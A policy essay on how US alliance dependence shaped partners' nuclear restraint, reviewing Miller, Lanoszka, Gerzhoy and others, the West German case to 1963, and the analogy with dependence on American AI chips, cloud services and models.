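# Alliance dependence and US leverage: nuclear restraint by partners and the comparison with AI

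## Alliances, nuclear supply and AI supply: the background

Since the 1950s the United States has tried to stop other countries, both friends and enemies, from building nuclear weapons. Many of those friends relied on it for their defence, and some also for reactor fuel, loans or export sales. Today many governments rely on American companies for the chips, data centres and models behind artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars dispute how far such reliance lets Washington change what a partner does, and researchers can test this question on some seventy years of nuclear cases.

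*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) counts about thirty states that at least considered getting nuclear weapons after 1945. More than half were on the American side, and only three (China, North Korea and Romania) had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had explored getting nuclear weapons, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. This is puzzling because the strongest nuclear power had promised to defend these American allies, so one would expect them to need a bomb least.

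Most American partners that considered building nuclear weapons gave up the idea. Britain and France built arsenals, as did Israel and Pakistan, which Lanoszka lists as partners without a defence treaty. West Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia did not. American adversaries did not always succeed either. China and North Korea built weapons, but Iraq and Libya never finished, Iraq because it lost a war first.

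Any count of the states that considered building nuclear weapons depends on what qualifies as considering them. Common datasets rely mainly on what leaders said, so they include Indonesia but leave out Japan, Italy and West Germany. Lanoszka also counts states that sought certain fuel plants without proper inspection, whatever their leaders said in public. Such plants are a warning sign because they can also produce the explosive material for a bomb.

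### Two routes to bomb material

Both routes start with uranium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope, or atomic variant, that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot sustain one. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by turning the uranium into gas and spinning it in centrifuges to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the main enrichment levels in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). A typical power reactor uses fuel enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more is called "highly enriched" and can be used in a weapon, if the builder has enough of it and enough skill. Weapons designers prefer 90 percent or more.

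Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time it reaches 4 percent. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, must remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 percent, and only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. A country that can make its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the separation that a bomb requires. According to the Council on Foreign Relations guide *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, the remaining time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, called the "breakout time", is often just months. Building the weapon itself takes further technology.

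The other route uses plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Uranium in a working reactor absorbs neutrons, and some of it turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the rest of the fuel. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, not isotopes of the same one. But spent fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote handling. A state that wants bombs will usually run its reactor to favour plutonium-239, the most useful isotope, though the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that ordinary reactor plutonium also works. Even if such a bomb misfired, it could release energy equal to about 1,000 tons of TNT.

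Reprocessing also has a civilian purpose, since separated plutonium can fuel reactors, and India used this purpose as cover. *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) reports that India pointed to a programme for plutonium-fuelled reactors, obtained a reprocessing plant, and used the plant for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first bomb. In 2020 the world's civilian stock of separated plutonium was about 316 tons, nearly 40,000 times that amount.

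### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Its eleven articles are online in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection) on all their nuclear material. Members may export nuclear material, or the equipment for making it, to states without nuclear weapons only where safeguards will apply. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that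 extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea left in 2003.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel under inspection, and Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. A government can therefore comply with the treaty and still come within months of a weapon. This is a form of what strategists call hedging, which means keeping the means to build a weapon without openly building one. West Germany and Japan both joined the treaty, and both acquired enrichment and reprocessing. The treaty sets no penalty for cheating.

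American pressure has largely targeted activities that the NPT does not prohibit. South Korea is an NPT member like Japan, yet when Lanoszka wrote in 2018, its agreements with the United States still barred it from reprocessing. Washington disliked reprocessing because of the proliferation risk, but it was selective about whose plants it opposed, according to *Fissile Material Basics* from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research.

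### Protection, and what else a client might need

A security guarantee is a promise by one state, the patron, to defend another, the client, possibly with nuclear weapons. Such promises are hard to believe fully because no authority above governments can enforce them. Lanoszka points out that the written versions are also often vague, even though the client's survival may depend on them. Patrons have reason to be vague, since a bold client may drag them into an unwanted war if the promise is too firm. But a promise that is too loose makes the client fear abandonment, meaning the withdrawal of the patron's troops, arms or promise of defence.

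In Lanoszka's account, clients therefore judge a patron's guarantee more by the conventional troops in their territory than by the nuclear weapons there. In Seoul in 1977, for example, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that Washington could settle the country's nuclear question by giving it the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, since South Korea already had one, with American nuclear weapons on its soil. But President Jimmy Carter now planned to bring the American ground troops home.

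A client state may need more than troops from its patron, and these other needs create different kinds of leverage. Modern arms require spare parts and ammunition for decades, so the seller keeps some leverage after the sale, though other countries also sell arms. A power reactor needs fresh fuel at regular intervals, and a country that cannot enrich uranium has to buy enriched uranium from one that can. Reactors are also expensive, so buyers often seek export credit, a loan that the seller's government provides or backs. A country that relies on exports may also sell so much to American customers that losing them would hurt it more than losing any of this support.

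A client's dependence on its patron should be measured by what it would still lose after finding what substitutes it could. Leverage is the ability to change a state's conduct by threatening to withhold, or promising to supply, something it needs. A patron can have little leverage even over a client that depends on it heavily. For example, if a client started its weapons programme because it feared abandonment, a threat to withdraw troops confirms that fear. Threatening its fuel or credit does not have that drawback. Lanoszka thinks such economic and technological pressure is the patron's best remaining tool, but other scholars disagree.

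### The AI supply chain

Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations over text, images or other data, and the finished model needs more calculation each time someone uses it. The industry calls this processing power compute. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and applications. A single hardware layer is too coarse for analysing who can cut off whom, because chip designers, makers of chip-making machines and the firms that run the factories are in different countries.

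American companies design most AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and that Google's and Amazon's own designs provide much of the rest. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli 2026) gives a higher figure for Nvidia, 88 percent, but that number comes from a 2024 report and covers only graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells. The difference hardly matters for Washington, since Google and Amazon are American too. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, is far behind. In its overview *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

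In the next stage, factories print circuits onto silicon with light, using extreme ultraviolet light for the finest patterns. Ereli describes the Dutch company ASML as holding an effective monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet machines. This is one of the clearest examples of a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off.

The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips to other firms' designs, does most of the fabrication. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) reports TrendForce's market estimates that TSMC took 70.4 percent of contract chipmakers' revenue in the last quarter of 2025, South Korea's Samsung 7.1 percent and China's SMIC 5.2 percent. Counterpoint Research, which defines the market somewhat differently, puts TSMC's share at 73 percent for the second quarter of 2026. These shares cover chips for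 all uses, including phones and cars, so they probably understate TSMC's role in AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components explorer* measures the parts that go into the leading AI chips, and the processor wafers and advanced packaging it tracked all came from TSMC. This concentration constrains Washington too, because American chip designers have no other manufacturer of comparable size to use.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an earlier dataset, put the American share of the large machines it covered at about 75 percent and the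 Chinese share at 15 percent. Other countries share the remainder or rent computing. When a foreign bank or ministry rents through the cloud, it never holds the chips, and the provider can end the service remotely. A chip installed in the customer's own building would keep running. In the nuclear case, rented computing would correspond to fuel deliveries, which a supplier can stop, and an installed chip to a reactor that the supplier has already built.

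The last stage of the supply chain is the models themselves. The best-known developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) are American companies, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable ones. Revenue probably overstates American control of this stage, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have published models that anyone can download and run. A government that loses access to an American model can switch to one of these, with some loss of quality, whereas no comparable fallback exists for an ASML machine.

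Where a company is based is also a poor guide to what its government can do. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, including helium, and records separately where the supplying firms are based and where the work happens. Swiss firms appear in nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms appear in one position, but four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a firm's home country nor the location of its work establishes government control. Washington has to act on most of this chain through private companies, and those at the machine and factory stages are not American.

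The chip shortage strengthens the US position for now. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in May 2026 that chip production had become the limit on how fast anyone could add compute, and that this gave the United States more leverage. The shortage also makes it harder for the United States to share chips with partners, since American companies want the same chips.

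### What the comparison has to test

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of bomb material, because both are physical inputs from few suppliers, which governments might control. Critics argue that AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology, that AI work is hard to detect and led by private firms, and that people disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts many of these differences but still finds the comparison worthwhile, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

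The comparison between the two kinds of dependence can withstand most of those objections because it concerns how a client behaves when Washington can withhold something it needs. It does not require AI to resemble a bomb. The question for the cases is whether reliance on American chips, cloud services and models gives the United States the leverage over its partners that reliance on American troops, arms, fuel, credit and markets gave it over their nuclear programmes, however large that leverage was.

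In the nuclear cases, Washington could usually threaten to withhold one thing to prevent another. It could hold back a loan to stop a reprocessing plant, for example, and a client that complied still got its loan. AI is different because the chips that a partner wants for its hospitals and banks can also train the models that might worry Washington. Withholding the chips removes the capability directly, whether or not the partner changes its mind, so it is more denial than leverage. To use leverage in the strict sense, Washington has to supply the chips and ask for something in return.

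## What research says about dependence and US pressure

American sanctions have rarely stopped a country that was already working on nuclear weapons. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 cases in which Washington punished an active programme, and the punishment worked in only three. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea since 2002. Yet Miller regards American pressure as one of the main reasons so few countries have the bomb. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), three of the book's four reviewers broadly accepted that claim and the fourth doubted it.

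### Why the sanctions record misleads

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that leaders weigh the likely punishment before they begin a weapons programme. A country that depends heavily on the United States has a lot to lose, so if it believes the threat, it never begins. The countries that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, and sanctions on them fail. This selection effect distorts the record of sanctions, because the states most likely to yield never start a programme and so are never sanctioned. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares this to judging speed limits by looking only at the drivers who got tickets.

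A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 8 of 20 states would start a weapons programme if nobody threatened them, and that 6 of those 8 depend heavily on the United States. A credible threat deters all 6. The other 2 start anyway, come under sanctions and carry on. Counting only sanctions episodes would give a success rate of 0 out of 2, even though the threat prevented 6 of 8 programmes.

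The count would also be 0 out of 2 if only 2 states had ever wanted the bomb and the threat had deterred neither. A low success rate is therefore no evidence of whether threats work, so Miller's case has to depend on which countries started programmes, and when.

The timing matters because, in Miller's account, the threat became credible only in the second half of the 1970s. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Congress responded with laws that limited a president's freedom to look away:

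- The Symington Amendment of 1976 ended economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing equipment without full international inspection.
- The Glenn Amendment of 1977 made the rule on reprocessing stricter, and extended the cut-off to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that set off a nuclear explosion.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred American reactor and fuel exports to countries without nuclear weapons unless they opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors.

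Presidents could waive these penalties, and Jimmy Carter did so to keep fuel going to India. Even so, a government that started a programme after 1976 had to expect punishment unless a president waived it. Miller thinks Washington also gained credibility by acting on its threats, as it did against South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s.

Miller tested the argument with a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He measured a country's dependence by its trade with the United States, the American economic and military aid it received, and the American troops on its soil. He then used statistical models to compare how dependence related to the pursuit of nuclear weapons before and after 1976. Miller reports that dependence significantly reduced the odds that a country would pursue the bomb,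 and that the pattern after 1976 held whether or not the model included NPT membership.

According to Brown University's profile of the author, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980. The profile names only two that began later, Iran and Iraq, and neither depended much on the United States.

Lanoszka's list of weapons programmes allows a rough check, though some of its dates are debatable. If resumed programmes count as starts, the list has eleven starts from 1960 to 1980, about one every two years, and four from 1981 to 2012, or one every eight years. At least five of the first eleven were in countries aligned with Washington at the time (Argentina, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa and Taiwan). Three of the later four were in Algeria, Romania and Syria, which were closer to Moscow. The fourth was Taiwan's return to weapons work in 1987,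 which is hard to square with Miller's argument because few countries depended more on the United States.

The fall in the number of starts is probably too large to be chance. The change in who started is less certain because it rests on few cases. American partners accounted for at least five of the eleven starts before 1981 and one of the four afterwards. A worldwide sample adds many observations of countries that started nothing, but very few additional starts.

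Miller also attributes the few sanctions that worked to miscalculation by the governments they targeted. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s, so they had little reason to expect punishment. Iraq, and for a time Iran, expected American sanctions but met much broader international ones. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, the doctoral thesis behind the book, Miller similarly concludes from Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat can halt a running programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

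This part of the theory is harder to test because it requires knowing what a government expected. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points out that Miller mostly infers this from what governments then did. A government might fully believe a threat and still carry on because it hoped to keep the programme secret or expected to lose American support anyway. Miller agreed that more evidence from inside these governments would have improved the book, and blamed closed archives and language barriers for its absence. Such evidence is probably scarcest for the successes that matter most to the theory, since a country that never started a programme may have left few records of why.

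### Was the threat credible, and to whom?

The historian Jayita Sarkar, the most sceptical of the four reviewers, thinks that Washington made too many exceptions for the threat of sanctions to matter much. Besides Carter's supply of nuclear fuel to India, Sarkar cites American silence after a suspected South African nuclear test in 1979 and American tolerance of Pakistan's nuclear programme while Washington needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. Miller replies that the policy still changed a great deal. Before 1964, the United States rarely threatened sanctions over nuclear weapons, and it gave Britain nuclear help after the British had built a bomb. Afterwards, it threatened and imposed sanctions much more often, including against allies.

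Exceptions do not disprove the theory, since a threat can deter even when it is not certain to be carried out. But a client state that thought itself indispensable to Washington had good reason to expect an exception.

Sarkar also objects, more fundamentally, that Miller treats the dependence of American allies as more or less constant. After the oil shock and the end of the dollar-based system of fixed exchange rates in the 1970s, Washington needed Western Europe and Japan to help manage the world economy. This reverse dependence, the patron's reliance on something its client supplies, made sanctions against those allies less plausible. Sarkar concludes that the laws soothed critics in Congress and otherwise did little.

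In response, Miller points to the later 1970s, when the United States derailed the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes and pushed France and West Germany towards stricter nuclear export policies. Miller concedes that the United States failed to persuade its allies to give up civilian reprocessing.

Both accounts fit the record if leverage varied between allies, as Miller's own theory would predict. The Symington and Glenn amendments cut off aid, and by the late 1970s West Germany and Japan received hardly any. American law could threaten their reactor fuel, but it did not automatically put their trade or their protection by American troops at risk. South Korea and Taiwan had much more to lose. So it seems too strong to say that the sanctions policy "did little", though that may be roughly right for the richest allies.

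### When a threat needs a promise

Gene Gerzhoy built a theory of military protection around the point that a threat can sway a client only if the client can avoid the threatened loss by complying. Miller (2016) summarises the theory in a review in *Article Review 50*. A client in dangerous surroundings can never be sure that its patron's protection will last, so it will want nuclear weapons as a hedge even while it is protected. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They include Britain, France, West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which hosted American troops and nuclear weapons.

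If protection does not remove a client's temptation to seek nuclear weapons, the patron has to add pressure. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from the West German case that a patron may have to threaten a client with military abandonment. In the full theory, the patron must also promise to keep protecting the client if it complies. Whether the client gives in depends on how much it relies on the patron for its defence. Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, reaches a similar view from West Germany and South Korea, arguing that a patron that relies on guarantees alone, or on threats alone, is likely to find the client secretly developing nuclear capabilities while still under its protection.

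A simple condition shows why the threat and the assurance both matter. It is a simplification, and none of these scholars puts it this way. A client yields when

(p − q) × L > B

where

- p is the chance that it loses American support if it defies Washington,
- q is the chance that it loses that support anyway,
- L is how much the loss would hurt, and
- B is what the weapons programme is worth to it.

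A client that defies Washington gains B but expects to lose p × L, whereas it still expects to lose q × L if it complies. Washington's leverage therefore comes only from the difference between those two expected losses.

Suppose a client that defies its patron faces a loss of L = 100 with probability p = 0.8, and its programme is worth B = 50. A client that trusts its patron, and puts the chance of the same loss after complying at q = 0.1, saves an expected 70 by giving up the programme, so it yields. A client that puts q at 0.5 saves only 30, so it keeps the programme. Even making the loss certain after defiance (p = 1) would not change the second client's decision, because complying would then save it exactly 50, which is no more than the programme is worth. The patron would have to get this client to trust it more.

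In these terms, Miller's theory is mostly about p and L. The laws of the 1970s raised p, and dependence determines L. Gerzhoy adds q, which also matters for economic sanctions. Miller (2019) urges Washington to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful after a bargain, for instance with government export credits, and to stop making it conditional on changes in the other country's behaviour on several unrelated matters. If relief comes late or never, a country remains under sanctions after giving up its programme, and the next country to receive an American offer can see that.

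The same calculation applies to rewards. Andrew Coe, another of the book's reviewers, says that American inducements failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped. An unconditional gift leaves p and q equal, so making it larger does not strengthen the incentive to stop. Miller replied that the book does not rank rewards below sanctions in general, and that a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked with Pakistan.

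Gerzhoy's theory is less definite about how a patron lowers q. In a review, Miller asks how many troops, and what kind of consultation, would be enough to assure a client, and finds no clear answer. He also asks why clients start nuclear programmes at all if they can foresee the pressure. They might hope to hide the work or trade it for something. Miller himself suggests that clients before the 1970s did not foresee the pressure because the United States did not yet have a reputation for enforcing nonproliferation.

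### Lanoszka's objection

The condition treats p, q and B as separate numbers, but a threat of abandonment may change all three. Lanoszka considers a client already shaken by a large troop withdrawal that it did not expect or agree to. A threat to withdraw more troops raises p, as the patron intends. It also raises q, because it suggests that the patron may leave regardless, and it raises B, because it makes having its own arsenal look more useful to the client.

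Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a threat raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 and q from 0.1 to 0.4, while L stays at 100. Compliance saves the client 40 both before and after the threat, so the patron gains no leverage, and the bomb is now worth more to the client.

Threats to end an alliance have practical weaknesses too. The United States cannot drop a public treaty quickly, because Congress and several government departments are involved. After Richard Nixon approached China, the American alliance with Taiwan took about a decade to end. If Washington carried out such a threat, other allies might doubt their own guarantees, and an adversary might see a chance to attack.

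Economic and technological pressure avoids most of this, since it leaves the client's defences, and so B, roughly as they were. Lanoszka suggests that one measure of the client's exposure is its trade with the patron as a share of its economy. A patron can also cut aid that the client's government needs to stay in power, attack its currency or seize its assets. Lanoszka expects sanctions on the nuclear programme itself to be most effective, such as blocking the credit, technology and materials for nuclear power, whether the client wants them for energy or weapons.

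The political scientist Robert Pape has argued that nationalism makes societies willing to endure a lot of economic punishment. Daniel Drezner, however, found that states seldom sanction their allies, but that when they do, they win more concessions than they get from adversaries.

How much the objection weakens Gerzhoy's argument depends on whether a patron can convince its client that it will leave if the client builds a bomb and stay if the client does not. A good assurance would keep q low while the threat raises p. This seems feasible for a patron whose commitment otherwise looks solid. It is much harder for one that is already withdrawing troops to save money or to improve relations with the client's enemy, because those reasons for leaving will remain after the client complies.

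Lanoszka also doubts that other countries learned much from American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. Washington applied it quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan, and the two US clients later returned to suspicious nuclear work. The secrecy supports his doubt less than the later nuclear work does, since Congress passed the sanctions laws in public. The later work suggests that even very dependent states had not given up their nuclear ambitions for good.

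Lanoszka and Miller agree that preventing a nuclear weapons programme is easier than reversing one, but they disagree about what prevents it. Miller thinks it is mainly the fear of losing American support, while Lanoszka thinks it is mainly confidence that the support will last, which clients judge by the American troops on their soil. Miller's measure of dependence also includes those troops, so finding that countries hosting American forces pursue the bomb less often would not by itself show whether they were afraid or reassured.

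### Rival explanations

If reassurance is the main reason allies forgo nuclear weapons, a guarantee should be enough on its own. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combine statistics on many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They find that guarantees significantly reduce a country's inclination to seek nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy's figure of 12 out of 27, or 44 percent, is weaker evidence against this finding than it appears, for two reasons. By Lanoszka's dates, Britain and France began their programmes in 1945 and 1946, before they had a guarantee under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. The figure also needs a comparison with equally threatened countries that had no guarantee, because patrons tend to protect countries in danger, which are also the countries most tempted to build a bomb.

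Other statistical studies disagree about how much a guarantee contributes to nuclear restraint. Of those that Lanoszka reviews, one finds that an alliance with a major power makes a state less likely even to consider nuclear weapons. Another finds little difference in weapons programmes between states with and without a nuclear protector. A third, which tested many possible causes against each other, finds only a weak link. Guarantees probably encourage restraint but leave a good deal of it unexplained.

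Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that protection can suffice because a client has no use for its own bomb if its patron faces all the same serious threats and is strong enough to deal with them. Miller's review cites West Germany as a counterexample. The United States shared the country's only serious threat, the Soviet Union, and stationed hundreds of thousands of troops in West Germany, yet West German leaders were still interested in nuclear weapons. This is a problem for the theory's account of what clients want, but less so for its account of what stopped the West Germans, since Debs and Monteiro also credit American coercion.

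The NPT is another possible explanation, because it came into force in 1970, only six years before Miller's dividing line. Fuhrmann therefore suspects that the treaty caused some of the apparent effect of the sanctions laws. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes during those six years, and that most of the countries that worried Washington did not ratify the treaty at first. This is decent evidence that the treaty was not enough by itself, but it may have grown stronger as more countries joined, or made sanctions easier to justify. Miller concedes that the treaty's separate effect is hard to determine.

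In the same years, after the Indian test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to limit what they would sell. Macdonald doubts that anyone can fully separate the group's effect from that of American sanctions. Miller asks why such controls would have restrained only countries close to the United States. The Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the group, so countries not aligned with the United States should also have found nuclear technology harder to get. Yet, by Miller's account, no country firmly aligned with Washington has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. Taiwan's return to weapons work in 1987 is again the exception, if it counts as a start.

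Sarkar argues instead that Washington could not control even its allies' nuclear exports. Before 1980, European allies sold enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt. Miller replies that there are no clear cases of European governments sponsoring such sales after 1980. If Miller is right, American pressure on suppliers worked, but slowly, and too late to keep the technology from some buyers.

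Nuclear exports can also be a source of leverage, which complicates the case for cutting them off. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the conventional view that civilian nuclear power usually opens the way to a bomb. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, argue that American nuclear exports spread knowledge that a weapons programme could use but also give Washington leverage over the buyer. A supplier that refuses every sale avoids spreading that knowledge but loses the leverage, since it has nothing left to withhold.

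Etel Solingen instead explains nuclear choices by the client's domestic politics. She argues that governments whose popularity depends on trade and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons, because a weapons programme would scare off the partners they need. Governments that rely on nationalism and economic self-sufficiency lose less by building a bomb, and may gain support at home. Her theory is probably the hardest rival to separate from Miller's, since a country that trades a lot often trades a lot with the United States. Miller's 2014 article itself describes the countries that still pursued weapons after the late 1970s as "insulated, inward-looking regimes".

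In principle, the two theories make different predictions. Solingen's predicts restraint from any open economy, including one that sold mainly to Europe or Japan, and it gives no special reason for a change in 1976. A drop in new programmes just after the American laws therefore somewhat favours Miller's theory. But South Korea and Taiwan were becoming export economies in the same years, so their restraint fits either theory.

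Coe and Jane Vaynman emphasize Moscow's role. They argue that if the United States had let its allies have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies have them too. Both superpowers would then have lost influence over their allies without gaining much on each other, so they colluded to stop everyone else from getting the weapons. Miller objects that Coe and Vaynman give too much weight to France's bomb, when the documents show that it was China's first test in 1964 that changed American policy.

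That reply concerns why Washington wanted to stop proliferation, but Soviet restraint may still have made American pressure more effective. According to Coe, an American committee that reviewed the problem after the Chinese nuclear test concluded that the United States could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons only with Soviet cooperation. South Korea or West Germany would probably not have turned to Moscow for protection, but less committed states could have played the two superpowers off against each other. For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was the only other power that could supply many substitutes for American support, and it also opposed new nuclear states.

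Anderson and colleagues point out that Washington must be strong compared with other great powers as well as with its target, or the target can get help elsewhere. This relative strength has declined. Measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences, the American share of world output fell from 20 to 16 percent between 1990 and 2021, while China's rose from about 3 to 19 percent. The reactor market has changed more sharply. Of the 33 power reactors that foreign builders began work on between 2000 and the early 2020s, American companies supplied 4, while Chinese and Russian companies supplied 19.

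When the United States negotiated a nuclear agreement with Vietnam in 2014, it had to settle for a non-binding statement that Vietnam would not enrich uranium. Russia was willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions, and so was Japan, an American ally.

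## West Germany, 1954 to 1969

Gerzhoy built his theory of threats and assurance on West Germany, while Lanoszka uses it to argue that American pressure achieved little. Both accept that the country depended heavily on American protection. It lay on the front line against Soviet forces that outmatched NATO's conventional armies, and by the early 1960s six American divisions were stationed there. If dependence on a patron's troops gives the patron leverage over a client's nuclear choices, the West German case should show it.

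### The 1954 promise and its gaps

In 1954 the Western allies agreed to let West Germany rearm and join NATO. In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to produce nuclear weapons. Schrafstetter, in *The Long Shadow of the Past*, points out that the promise covered only production on West German soil. West Germany could still acquire a bomb from someone else or help build one in another country.

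Adenauer also thought that the promise might lapse. When President John F. Kennedy asked him in November 1961 whether he would keep it, Adenauer said he would, as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". He added that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had accepted this reading. According to Lanoszka, a State Department study in 1962 could not confirm that Dulles had done so.

### The project with France and Italy

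Adenauer began to seriously doubt American protection in the summer of 1956. On 13 July the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The report was unsubstantiated but believable, because Eisenhower's strategy already relied on nuclear weapons to replace expensive soldiers. Adenauer warned Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States, and that autumn he predicted that American troops would leave within three or four years.

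At about the same time, Eisenhower was saying privately that he could not withdraw divisions from Europe, partly because of the effect on Adenauer. But Adenauer's fear had some basis. Byun (2024) describes how successive US administrations hoped to build up France and West Germany until they could face the Soviet Union alone, so that the Americans could go home.

In October 1956 Adenauer promoted his minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, to minister of defence. According to Lanoszka, West Germany formed a partnership with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons that same year, and their joint project began in December 1957. The 1954 promise applied only to German territory, so the partnership did not technically break it. The US government knew that the three governments were working together on something but was unsure whether it involved weapons.

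Charles de Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France. The United States had not stopped it, and Eisenhower may not have wanted to. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, a summary of declassified documents, notes that Eisenhower did not object to a German bomb, on the grounds of "one main enemy at a time". The episode therefore does not show whether American threats work. It does support Lanoszka's view that fear of abandonment makes clients want nuclear weapons, though Bonn had other motives too. Schrafstetter lists the desire for equality with Britain and France, the hope of bargaining power with Moscow over German reunification, and the lack of any say in a war that would be fought on German soil. A NATO exercise in 1955 had simulated more than five million West German casualties.

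Washington tried to address the last of these concerns by giving the West German army a role in nuclear defence. In March 1958 the West German parliament agreed to equip the army with short-range nuclear systems under a "dual-key" arrangement, in which German soldiers would operate the missiles and the Americans would keep custody of the warheads. Thousands of people protested. The Social Democrats hoped to win a state election on the issue that July, but they lost, and most of the protest had faded by 1960. Public opposition was probably not the reason West Germany didn't acquire a bomb in those years.

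### Kennedy's warnings

Kennedy worried about a German bomb much more than Eisenhower had. In September 1962 he told the British defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, that if West Germany began a weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider stationing forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". This is the bluntest threat in the documents the Wilson Center summarises, but Kennedy made it to a British minister, and the summary includes no offer to Bonn in return for restraint.

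The pressure on Bonn itself came after January 1963, when Adenauer and de Gaulle signed a treaty of friendship. American officials feared that the treaty would lead to joint nuclear work and warned the Germans that siding with de Gaulle would put the American commitment to Europe at risk. In February Kennedy raised his doubts with the new defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, who assured him that West Germany would not go on any nuclear "adventures", alone or with the French. In *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler*, a memorandum of 27 February, Kennedy (1963) described the meeting and still doubted that Bonn would keep the 1954 promise.

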